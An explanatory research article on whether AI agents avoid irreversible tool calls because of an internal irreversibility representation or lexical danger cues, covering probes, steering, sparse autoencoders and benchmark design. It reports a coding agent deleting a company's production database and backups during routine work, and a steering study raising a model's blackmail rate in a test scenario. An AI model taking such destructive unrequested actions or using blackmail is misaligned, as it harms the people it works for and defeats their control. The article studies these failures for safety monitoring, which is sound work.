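# Testing whether an AI agent avoids destructive actions because it represents irreversibility or because it recognises dangerous-looking words

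## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, a database client or an email account. A tool call is destructive if it removes or overwrites something of value. It is also irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state with the means, time and money available. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensating action exists or its cost is prohibitive. Developers want agents to avoid irreversible calls, or at least to ask first, and agents often do hold back, but the reason is much less clear. An agent that declines to delete a database may have an internal estimate that the loss would be permanent, or it may just be reacting to the wording of the command. The difference matters when the agent encounters a tool whose name gives no hint of danger. Interpretability research, which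 studies the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, offers ways to find out which explanation is correct.

### One agent, two tool calls

Suppose an operator asks an agent to tidy up an old software project without naming any commands. The agent considers `rm -rf build/`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. It refuses to run the command, even though the folder holds only files that a compiler can regenerate in a minute. It then calls `archive.finalize()`, which, according to the documentation in its context, purges the only copy of the project's records.

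So the agent has it backwards if permanence is what it should care about. Several mechanisms inside a model could produce avoidance, but only some of them would produce this mistake.

An *abstract irreversibility representation* is an internal state that tracks whether anyone can undo an action, regardless of the words, tools or file names involved. A *lexical hazard feature* is much shallower and tracks particular tokens, commands or file names that tend to accompany danger, such as `rm -rf` or `prod`. *Rival concepts* are general properties that often accompany irreversibility but differ from it, such as harmfulness, missing permission, or writing instead of reading. They need not be shallow. A model that tracks harm well may behave sensibly nearly all the time and still have no internal state that tracks whether a loss is permanent. A model could also rely on more than one of these, and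 a mixture is probably the safest assumption.

The table below shows how the agent would behave if only one of them determined its actions. The last column adds a call that any programmer would recognise as dangerous.

| What drives the avoidance | `rm -rf build/` | `archive.finalize()` | Unrequested `DROP TABLE` on a live database with no backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract irreversibility representation | goes ahead | stops | stops |
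| Lexical hazard feature | stops | goes ahead | stops |
| Rival concept: harm | goes ahead | stops | stops |
| Rival concept: missing permission (the operator named neither clean-up call) | stops | stops | stops |
| Rival concept: writing instead of reading | stops | stops | stops |
| Mixture | depends on the weights | depends on the weights | stops |

The last column shows why good behaviour on familiar commands doesn't establish why an agent avoids destructive actions. Dropping a live table looks dangerous, does harm, exceeds the operator's request, writes to a database and is permanent. An agent could pass many such tests by detecting just one of these properties, whichever it was.

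The two clean-up calls are better evidence, though weaker than they look. The agent's actual pattern fits the lexical row, or a mixture in which the lexical part dominates. But even if an agent got both calls right, the result wouldn't distinguish harm from irreversibility, since those two rows are identical. The agent might even have got `archive.finalize()` right for a lexical reason, because the documentation contains the alarming word "purges". To rule that out, a tester would have to state the same fact in bland language.

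There is some prior reason to take the lexical explanation seriously. To represent a call as irreversible, a model has to predict the call's consequences, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports disagreement over whether language models have internal models of the world that support such predictions. It cites LeCun and colleagues for the view that models which generate text one token at a time lack them in principle. This task may require less, though. With the documentation in its context, the agent has to understand one sentence and retain its content until it picks a tool, which doesn't require simulating a storage system.

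### A deletion nobody asked for

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies on the founder's account, reports that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small car rental software company, on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did so with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task and, according to the founder, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* confirmed that Railway later restored the data.

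The call was `volumeDelete`. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's post on Railway's own blog, explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. In April, the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once and could not be undone. Soon after the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours. This made the same command reversible for two days, a change that an internal state responding only to the command's characters cannot reflect.

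The backups were deleted too, because they were stored in the same volume as the data. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes the founder calling this "a fact buried in" Railway's documentation. This resembles the `archive.finalize()` example, because the consequence was in the documentation and not in the operation's name.

*Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds* (Raj) reproduces the explanation that the agent gave the founder afterwards, in which it called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". The model can evidently apply the word "irreversible" when someone asks, but the explanation cannot show whether any corresponding state was active in the seconds before it made the deletion call. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy of the system used for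 testing. If it really did make that guess, its mistake was about what the call would affect, and it may have had no false belief about permanence.

### Reading the internal state

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, typically a few dozen. After each layer it holds a list of thousands of numbers for every token, called an *activation* and usually written h. The activations of interest here are the ones just before a tool call, when the model has read the documentation but has not yet written the command. Studies differ in which tokens they use. *Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful steps by command-line agents, uses the last token before the action. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), which estimates how risky the next tool call is, averages over the last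 32 tokens.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations while the model itself stays unchanged. Researchers collect activations for, say, a few hundred irreversible actions and as many reversible ones, and fit a vector w and a number b so that the score

score = w·h + b

comes out high for the first group and low for the second. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight in w and adds up the results. With invented numbers, and three dimensions in place of thousands, w = (1, 0.5, −2), h = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.2 give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. A logistic function then turns the score into a probability, here about 0.67.

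The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUC). It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose the positive cases are two irreversible actions, which score 0.9 and 0.6, and the negative cases are two reversible actions, which score 0.7 and 0.2. The irreversible action scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

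AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable cut-off. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes that classify requests as safe or unsafe. On one set of prompts, they reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, against 0.728 for the best *text-only baseline*, a classifier that uses the words but no activations. On a second set, at the default cut-off, the same kind of probe flagged roughly a third of benign requests that merely sound dangerous. These probes therefore detect more than a simple word count can, but they also respond to apparent danger, and a probe for irreversibility could easily do both.

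A probe can also score well by detecting something that merely correlates with the label. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the invention of linear probes to Alain and Bengio's work on image classifiers, and notes that later probes for the truth of a statement failed on matters as basic as negation. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* gives a clearer example. The researchers wrote the start of a harmful piece of advice as if the model had written it, then trained a probe to predict whether the model would continue the advice or correct itself. The best probe scored 0.80, but the same activations could be used to identify whether the advice was medical, legal or about security with a score of 0.999. When the researchers ran a *transfer test*, training the probe on one field and scoring it on another, the signal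 vanished in five of six pairings because the probe had relied on the topic.

### Changing the internal state

A probe only reads. To find out whether a state does anything, researchers have to alter it, and for that they mostly work with *directions*. A direction is a vector in the space of activations that they take to stand for one property. The simplest recipe is a difference of means,

v = μ₊ − μ₋,

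where μ₊ is the average activation over irreversible actions and μ₋ the average over reversible ones. *Steering* replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, with α setting the strength. *Ablation* removes whatever part of h lies along the direction: h becomes h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length one. If an abstract irreversibility representation governs the clean-up agent's caution, and v captures it, then adding v should make the agent hesitate over calls it would otherwise make, and removing v should make it careless about permanent losses while leaving the rest of its behaviour more or less alone.

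In *activation patching*, researchers run the agent twice, once with documentation that mentions a second copy of the records and once without. They copy activations from one run into the other and check whether the agent's choice of tool changes to match the run they came from. This method does not require a direction.

Steering can change which tool a model calls. Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode a reasoning model's decision to call a tool before it had produced any reasoning tokens, and they used steering to test whether that early decision shapes what follows. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering along the direction given by the difference between the average activations for two tools switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of held-out tool pairs, depending on which of eight models was steered.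 This experiment also faced the word-or-concept problem, because steering at the final layer could succeed simply by raising the score of the target tool's name. In the middle layers of three models, the direction switched more calls than one built only to raise that score, which is decent evidence that it carried part of the choice itself.

Steering experiments can also be misleading. When Zenity Labs steered a model along a direction for desperation, its rate of attempted blackmail in a test scenario rose from about 5% to about 20%. A random direction of the same size raised the rate to about 17%, and directions for cats, weather or geography also raised it. Most of the increase seems to have come from steering the model at all, rather than from the desperation direction in particular.

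A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end, without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

in which nearly all the z values are zero for any given token. Each dictionary item is an *SAE feature*, and researchers, or a language model working for them, usually label it from the texts on which it is most active. A feature active on `rm -rf` and `DROP TABLE` wherever they occur, even in a tutorial, would be a candidate lexical hazard feature. One that is also active on `archive.finalize()`, but falls silent once the documentation mentions a second copy, would be far more interesting. It may not be in the dictionary, however. SAE features reflect whatever was common in the training text, and Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*,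 warn that without data from agents an SAE may miss concepts that arise from acting in an environment.

### Having the information without using it

Another possible explanation for the call to `archive.finalize()` is that the agent represents the loss of the records as permanent, but this representation has little effect on the part of the computation that picks the tool.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found this pattern for a rival concept, missing permission. They gave three open-weight models scenarios in which an action was feasible but against a stated policy. Each scenario came in two forms, one asking the model to judge the action as ALLOW or BLOCK and the other asking it to choose a tool call. A probe trained on activations from the first form still worked on activations from the second, with AUROCs of 0.875, 0.840 and 0.756, even after the researchers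 had removed the telltale words and moved to families of scenario that the probe had never seen. (Those are the best layers, picked after the fact, so they flatter the probe a little.)

They then steered with a direction that reliably pushed the judgment toward BLOCK, but the choice of tool barely changed. At matched strength, this direction had 2.1%, 3.6% and 1.0% of the effect of one derived from the tool choice itself. If the same is true of irreversibility, a successful probe would do little to explain why an agent holds back, and a reckless tool call would be poor evidence that the agent lacks the concept.

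### What researchers have tested so far

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole test on irreversibility itself. A full test would label actions by whether they are reversible, compare against text-only baselines, check transfer to unfamiliar tools, and include an intervention that changes what the agent does. Aghzal and colleagues describe interpretability work on agents in general as "almost entirely absent" from the literature. That now slightly overstates the gap, but the existing studies measure related properties, not irreversibility itself. Chen and colleagues measured compliance with a policy. In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, Sarfati predicts changes to existing files, many of which a backup could reverse.

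Tatsat and Shater probably come closest to this test. Their probe reads SAE features and classifies the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. Low mostly means looking something up, medium means limited creating or writing, and high covers logging in, sending messages out and executing dangerous commands. They assigned these tiers using groups of keywords, so a probe that had learned only the keywords could score well, and it would put `archive.finalize()` in whichever tier its name suggested. Their scale also rates logging in as high-risk, though it is usually easy to reverse. In their ablation, they set SAE features to zero and re-ran the probe. This tests the probe but, as they note, leaves open whether the same features control the agent's tool call.

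Luo and colleagues controlled for wording more carefully. They added harmless steps that imitate the syntax of malicious commands, so that their probe could not rely on memorised command patterns, and it identified harmful steps with an average accuracy of 97.32% across three models. But they labelled steps as malicious or benign, and counted every step of a benign task as benign. Under that rule, an accident like the one at PocketOS, a permanent deletion during routine work, would go into the training data as an example of safe behaviour.

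## Defining and labelling irreversible actions

A probe learns to reproduce the labels it is trained on. If researchers label `rm -rf` irreversible because it looks irreversible, a probe that has learned only the command's characters will score almost perfectly. Its AUROC won't reveal the problem, because the test labels follow the same rule. Tatsat and Shater's keyword tiers have this weakness. So does a baseline in *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a system for blocking agents' hard-to-reverse calls. The baseline gives a language model only a tool's name and arguments and asks it to answer REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. To expose a word-matching probe, labels have to depend on what happens after the call, and that requires a definition of "can be undone".

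### A definition from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, describes the world as a set of states. Actions move the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance, and a *policy* π is a strategy for choosing actions. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the reversibility of action a in state s as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to s within K steps:

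φ_K(s, a) = max_π P(back in s within K steps | take a in s, then follow π)

A value of 1 means that the best policy always returns to the earlier state, and 0 means that no policy ever does. The formula does not include the action's name. The reversibility of a command like `rm` depends on the state in which it is run, including whether a backup exists.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a closely related quantity to penalise agents for needless damage in small simulated grids. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

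R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever arriving. In that case φ without a step limit is the average of R(s′; s) over the states s′ that the action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. With γ below 1, slow routes count for less. At γ = 0.99, a certain recovery in 10 steps scores 0.90 and one in 100 steps scores 0.37, whereas φ with K = 50 gives them 1 and 0. The cut-off is cruder but easier to use for labelling, since a tester can just stop after K commands.

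### What the formula leaves open

An agent can never return exactly to an earlier state if the state includes the time. *Revisable by Design* handles this by leaving elapsed time out of the state and by separating the outside world from the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back. Other differences are harder to dismiss. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, the agent can push a box aside and later push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so an exact comparison counts the push as irreversible. Their appendix offers a softer comparison that gives a score of e^(−δ) for reaching a state at distance δ from the original. An identical state scores 1 and a state at distance 1 scores about 0.37, but somebody still has to choose how to measure distance.

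The better target for an undo is probably the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing, which may differ from the earlier state. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the old version destroys the colleague's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this on text files, and restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the current file with both the saved copy and the agent's version, removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

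The formula also doesn't specify whose abilities count. For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi require a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion was irreversible for the agent by the second requirement, even though Railway's engineers recovered the data. Either label is defensible, but a study of an agent's caution should probably label an action by whether the agent could undo it with its own credentials, and note separately whether a human could help.

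A definition of reversibility should also limit the cost and time of recovery. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines reversibility within a budget k and separates the cost of a recovery that might work from the cost of one that is guaranteed to. In its example of a shopping agent, every step costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart for 1. Getting from a placed order back to a full cart costs 3 if the order hasn't shipped and 12 if it has, provided all goes well. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, so the guaranteed cost has no upper limit. Recovery may also have a deadline. When Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) consulted experts about phone apps for *From Interaction to Impact*, the experts pointed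 to messages that the sender can retract only within a couple of minutes.

Finally, a researcher has to decide whether the label is graded. In a deterministic world φ is always 0 or 1. Values in between come from chance and do not measure how much is lost. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both score 0, which is why Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, a penalty based on how many states an action puts out of reach. In their example with two vases, breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable and scores 1/2. By the same formula, breaking both scores 3/4. This makes sense as a penalty, but as a probe label it would mix permanence with magnitude, which belongs under harm. Waghmare and Sufi instead use five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a bounded cost, hard to recover, and irreversible.

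### One file, deleted twice

This proposed procedure uses invented numbers. A tester sets up a sandbox, an isolated system that is easy to reset, containing a file called `ledger.csv`. The tester records the file's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and then runs `rm ledger.csv`. In one condition, a backup server holds a copy that the agent's credentials can reach, and in the other it doesn't. A recovery script can then use up to ten commands to search the trash folder, the version history and the backup server. The tester compares the hash of any restored file with the original hash, resets the sandbox and repeats the procedure 20 times per condition.

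With the backup, the script restores the file in 19 of 20 runs, failing once when it lost its connection, so the estimate of φ is 0.95. Without the backup, it restores the file in none of 20 runs. The command is the same in both cases, so a classifier given only the command cannot do better than chance.

If the runs are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.75 to 1 and 0 to 0.17. The larger uncertainty comes from testing only one script. The script is a single policy, while the formula takes the maximum over all policies, so the measured rate estimates only a lower bound on reversibility. Grinsztajn and colleagues define a separate, policy-dependent version of reversibility, which is what the script measures. Even where the script recovered the file in 0 of 20 runs, someone with forensic software might still recover it from the disk. Trying a second recovery method would reduce this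 uncertainty, but rerunning the same script would not.

### Errors in recovery labels

Sarfati used the first half of this procedure. After every tool call, the test software compared the hash of each file in the repository with a snapshot from the start of the episode, and it labelled the call an overwrite if an existing file had changed or disappeared. This detects changes, but a tester would also have to attempt recovery to label irreversibility.

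Labels of this kind describe outcomes, which can differ from what the model was trying to do. In one of Sarfati's episodes, the agent's script started in the wrong directory, found no file to edit and crashed, so the call counted as benign. When the agent then ran the same edit from the right directory, the call counted as an overwrite. A study of irreversibility should probably set failed calls aside.

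A recovery can also pass because the comparison covers too little. Waghmare and Sufi undid commits in Git, a version-control system, by the documented method. This restored the files, but if a merge had been in progress, the markers recording it were lost. Comparing only the project's files would have missed this. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created returned the database exactly to its original state, but also erased a row that someone had added later. A sandbox has no human recipients, so deleting a sent message from the outbox would look like a full recovery.

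### Errors of human and model raters

A rater can consider who receives a message, and can label calls that are too dangerous or expensive to execute. But raters fill gaps in the description with their own assumptions. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreements came from the open choices described above, such as who may perform the recovery and whether outside observers count. There were also clear mistakes, such as when the AI system suggested "no effect" for a browser search tool because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file. The low agreement suggests that raters need a detailed definition, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because it comes from one reviewer who had seen the suggestions.

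Models can label many more actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions in a sample of 998,481 tool calls "appear to be irreversible", such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, and they note that some of the actions may have been simulated. The figure is useful as a rough rate for ordinary traffic. If such ratings were used to train a probe, the labels would reflect whatever Claude associates with irreversibility, possibly including alarming words. Zhang and colleagues found that the language models they tested often overestimated a related property, the impact of actions in phone apps.

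Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network to put pairs of events in chronological order. They reason that if two events always occur in the same order, there is probably an irreversible step between them. Applying this method to agents' logs would require no recovery attempts or raters, but it would also mark as irreversible any steps that people could undo but never do.

Executing the action is a suitable way to label operations on files and databases. Raters are suitable for labelling emails and payments, provided they know the system's state and the definition of irreversibility and do not see the command.

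### Irreversibility beside its rival concepts

Even correct labels don't isolate irreversibility if the irreversible actions in the dataset are always the harmful or unauthorised ones too. Each action therefore needs separate scores for irreversibility, harm and permission. In the invented examples below, "irreversible" means that the agent cannot restore the earlier state with its own credentials.

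| Action and circumstances | Irreversible | Harmful | Lacks permission | Writes | Alarming words in the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build/`: a rebuildable folder, and the operator asked for its removal | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| `git push --force`: replaces a colleague's commits and halts the team's work; the agent has a copy; project rules forbid it | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
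| `DROP TABLE orders`: unrequested, on an idle PostgreSQL database, in a transaction that is still open | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `send_email()`: an invoice that the operator asked the agent to send | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| `archive.finalize()`: purges the only copy of records that the operator wanted to keep | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `shred -u`: destroys a former customer's data at the customer's and the operator's request | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
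| `get_record()`: reads a patient's file without authorisation | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| `grep "DROP TABLE" tutorial.sql`: searches a tutorial, as requested | no | no | no | no | yes |

An open transaction matters because PostgreSQL can roll back a dropped table until the transaction commits. Reading a patient's file violates privacy, but it doesn't change the records, and a developer can remove the text from the agent's context.

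A classifier that used only alarming words would match the irreversibility column in two of the eight rows. One that used only missing permission would match it in three (`rm -rf build/`, `archive.finalize()` and `grep`), one that used only harm in four, and one that used only writing in five. The rows are deliberately hard cases. These properties overlap far more in ordinary use, so a researcher has to balance them when building the dataset. Writing is the hardest to separate from irreversibility, because an action that changes nothing leaves nothing to undo. Reversible writes can show that a probe detects more than writing, but irreversible reads are scarce. The closest example is a web request that nominally fetches a page but sends private data out in its URL.

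### Fact, available information and belief

The labels so far describe the world, but an activation depends only on the model's weights and the text in its context. If nothing in that text mentions the backup of `ledger.csv`, the activations before the deletion are the same in both conditions, so no probe can distinguish the conditions. Railway's policy change is a real example, because it made the deletion call reversible even for agents whose training and context did not include the new rule.

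A probe might track any of three things. The *fact* is whether the agent can restore the earlier state. The *available information* is what a careful reader could conclude from the context and the model's training. The *belief* is what the model has concluded, which may be wrong even when the information is good.

Suppose that, according to the documentation, files are backed up nightly, but the backup job failed silently a week ago. Deleting the file is irreversible, but the available information indicates that it can be recovered, and a model that read the documentation properly would believe this. A probe that scores the deletion as reversible is therefore wrong about the deletion, but it may correctly reflect what the model believes. Now suppose the documentation includes a note on its ninth page that no backups exist, and the model overlooks it. The deletion is irreversible and the available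 information shows this, but the model believes the file can be recovered.

Sarfati's results suggest that a probe trained on outcomes can end up tracking something closer to what the model expects than to what happens. The probe's five false alarms on unfamiliar repositories were mostly edits that the model attempted and that failed. The 11 overwrites it missed were mostly indirect, such as a `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, within a test run. Sarfati concludes that the probe tracks intent when intent and outcome differ. A probe trained on recovery labels could similarly track whether the model believes an action can be undone rather than whether it can, although intent to edit is different from a belief about permanence.

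A safety monitor ultimately needs to know whether an action can actually be undone, while an explanation of why an agent holds back depends on whether the model believes it can be, since a backup that the model doesn't know about cannot influence its choice. Researchers can label the fact by attempting recovery, and the information available to the agent by giving raters its context. To label the belief, they can ask the model, in a separate run, how likely it is that the file could be restored. The answer is imperfect evidence, because Chen and colleagues found that a model's stated judgement can be inconsistent with its choice of tool. The most informative examples for the probe are those on which the three labels disagree. Researchers should score these separately, because if they make up only 2% of the test set, they will barely affect the overall AUROC.

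## Building prompts that separate consequence from wording

Commands that look dangerous often are dangerous, so ordinary agent logs are poor material for this test. Researchers can instead vary wording and consequence independently in a two-by-two design. One factor is whether the action is irreversible, which they establish by attempting recovery or asking informed raters. The other is whether the prompt contains alarming words, such as `rm -rf`, `DROP`, "purge" or "permanently". Researchers should check the whole context for a fixed list of these words, because they can cue the agent as easily in documentation as in a command.

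The counts below are invented. The word rule calls an action irreversible whenever the prompt contains an alarming word.

| Wording and consequence | Example | Ordinary sample | Balanced sample | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, irreversible | `DROP TABLE` on a live database with no backup | 180 | 100 | right |
| Bland, irreversible | `archive.finalize()`, with its effect documented in neutral language | 20 | 100 | wrong |
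| Alarming, reversible | `rm -rf build/` | 20 | 100 | wrong |
| Bland, reversible | renaming a file | 180 | 100 | right |

In the ordinary sample, the word rule is right about 180 + 180 = 360 of the 400 calls, or 90%. In the balanced sample, it is right about 200 of 400, no better than chance. It scores 0% on the two cells where wording and consequence conflict.

Suppose a classifier tracks irreversibility imperfectly and is right 80% of the time in every cell. It scores 80% on both the ordinary sample and the conflict cells, but the word rule scores higher on the ordinary sample. Training a probe on the ordinary sample also favours the words, because they predict the label better there. Even in a balanced sample, a total of 75% could mean 75% in every cell, or 100% where wording and consequence agree and 50% where they conflict, so researchers should report each cell separately.

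Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this design to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from a real request. Earlier studies had mostly compared benchmark questions with chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations, which were conversational test items and real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. A probe trained on the usual two combinations classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational test items as tests, which is almost exactly what would happen if it detected only format. After training on all four combinations, the probe misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and classified every conversational test item correctly.

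Devbunova points out that the first result doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The training data didn't require the probe to separate purpose from format. The second result is weaker than it looks, because all the real requests came from one collection of chats and all the test items came from other datasets. The probe may have learned to tell the collections apart. An irreversibility dataset would have the same flaw if all its blandly worded irreversible calls came from, say, one email simulator.

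### Keeping the command and changing an earlier fact

Researchers can fill the cells by keeping the command the same and changing something the agent read earlier. For example, before the agent decides whether to run `rm ledger.csv`, it can read a log showing either that last night's backup is intact or that it has expired.

Benchmarks for embodied AI (systems that act through a robot or other body) already use similar pairs. *GuardianBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, MSSBench, in which the safety of a household instruction depends on the accompanying image. *GuardianBench* keeps the scene fixed and pairs a safe instruction with an unsafe one.

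Changing only the earlier fact rules out the tool's name, its arguments and the length of the command as explanations for a probe's success, but not the words that report the fact. If "expired" appears only in irreversible prompts, the probe may be detecting that word. Leaving the backup out of the irreversible version is worse, because the probe could then predict the label from the word "backup" alone, and the prompts would also differ in length.

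The same problem affects the probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Its 16 training pairs match in style, length and topic, and differ only in wording that indicates a test or a real deployment. The paper argues that the probe is therefore unlikely to capture unrelated features. This argument is reasonable for style, length and topic, but a probe that detected only words like "benchmark" or "test" could still separate the pairs.

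The position of the note about the backup is easier to control. If the note always comes just before the command in irreversible prompts and several pages earlier in reversible ones, a probe can tell the prompts apart by how recently the note appeared. The note should appear in the same place in both prompts of a pair, and that place should vary from pair to pair.

### Tools with invented names

A prompt can introduce two invented tools, `vost` and `merrin`, whose names the model has never seen, unlike `rm`, which it has read about many thousands of times. Only the documentation describes what the tools do. One tool moves a record to a holding area for 30 days, and the other frees the record's storage at once. The researchers swap the two descriptions in half the prompts, so that each name refers to the irreversible tool equally often.

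This prevents the model from relying on what it has memorised about real commands or on accidental associations with the invented names. The vocabulary of the documentation ("holding area", "frees") and the order of the two descriptions could still affect the result, so the researchers should vary those too. The method also works for the cells that use alarming wording, for example with a tool called `obliterate()` that only hides a record from view.

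Invented tools, however, test whether the model can work out a command's consequence from a manual it has just read, while an agent in ordinary use relies heavily on what it already knows about Git or PostgreSQL. A probe could fail on `vost` and work well on `git reset`, so a dataset should contain both invented and real tools.

### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing a prompt removes the exact strings an agent might recognise. For example, "purges the only copy" can become "after this step, nobody holds the records". Translating the prompt into Finnish also changes the wording, but leaves commands and file names unchanged. A faithful paraphrase of an alarming sentence is usually still alarming, and "erases" has much the same associations as "purges". Paraphrases help most when they vary consequence and wording independently, describing a permanent loss blandly and a recoverable one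 dramatically.

A probe on a model's middle layers may still detect wording as well as meaning, so choosing a middle layer can't replace a bland paraphrase. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear classifiers were less able to recover which token the model had read at middle depth, but that the model's sensitivity to wording may persist there. The paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning.

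### Harmless uses of alarming words

XSTest, a prompt set used in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, contrasts "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar alarming words. Probes trained on other data can misclassify such prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests flagged 40 to 80% of the safe ones.

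Even this careful construction leaves cues in the text. On XSTest, a classifier using only prompt length has an AUROC of 0.508, about chance, but one using single words reaches 0.679, and one using short character sequences scores higher. The word and character classifiers were tested on types of prompt that were not in their training data, so some of the remaining cues must be fairly general.

For agents, the obvious harmless cases are searching a tutorial for `DROP TABLE` or printing a file called `delete_prod.sh`, both of which only read data. If these fill the alarming-but-reversible cell, a probe that detects whether an action changes data will appear to ignore alarming words. Most of that cell should consist of changes the agent can undo, such as running `rm -rf build/` or dropping a table inside an open transaction.

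In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built misleading prompts for three properties of a request, including whether it only reads or also changes something. Their probes beat the best text-based classifier on these prompts by 19.55 to 23.64 percentage points, so the probes were probably using more than surface cues. But the label for reading or changing follows the explicit verb in the request. "Find a hotel" counts as reading, even if the user means to book, and "verify availability and book" counts as changing. A probe could therefore do this part of the task, as defined, by recognising verbs for changing things.

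### Length and the habits of the writer

Researchers often have a language model write or rewrite the prompts, and patterns in its output can become cues. Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and some rewrites already had an answer filled in. The probe trained on the usual two cells flagged 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95% afterwards. The answers had hidden part of the format effect, but they could equally have created a false one.

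A model asked to write "an irreversible scenario" may use graver language, add more warnings or write a longer scenario. A safer method is to have the model write one neutral template with a blank, and have a script fill the blank with a statement of whether a backup exists. The two versions then differ only in that statement.

When prompts come from separate sources, researchers can match them by length. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw chat messages. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew a matching number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. This removes total length as a cue, but the two sources can still differ in sentence length or layout.

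### PRISM and PhysicalSafetyBench-1K

One published set of paired prompts concerns physical danger rather than irreversibility. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies instructions to household robots that sound harmless but are physically dangerous, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The paper's first version, from July 2026, introduced PhysicalSafetyBench-1K, which contains 1,000 pairs of one safe and one risky instruction. The pairs cover ten types of risk, including liquid near powered devices and objects near open flames, and the risky instructions contain no direct harm keywords.

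Their probe, PRISM, is a logistic regression that reads the activation of the instruction's last token at one layer. It classified 99.6% of the instructions correctly using activations from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. It caught 99.9% of the risky instructions and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the safe ones. When the researchers asked the same model to answer SAFE or UNSAFE, it caught 96.5% of the risky instructions but also rejected 67.8% of the safe ones, for an accuracy of 64.4%. Larger models did no better as judges, and the 32-billion-parameter model rejected 76% of the safe tasks.

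In each round of testing, PRISM had trained on about 1,600 labelled instructions from the same benchmark, while the judge had seen none. PRISM could have learned how this benchmark's safe and risky sentences differ, whether or not the difference involved danger. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the model's activations contain an understanding of danger that its answers fail to express.

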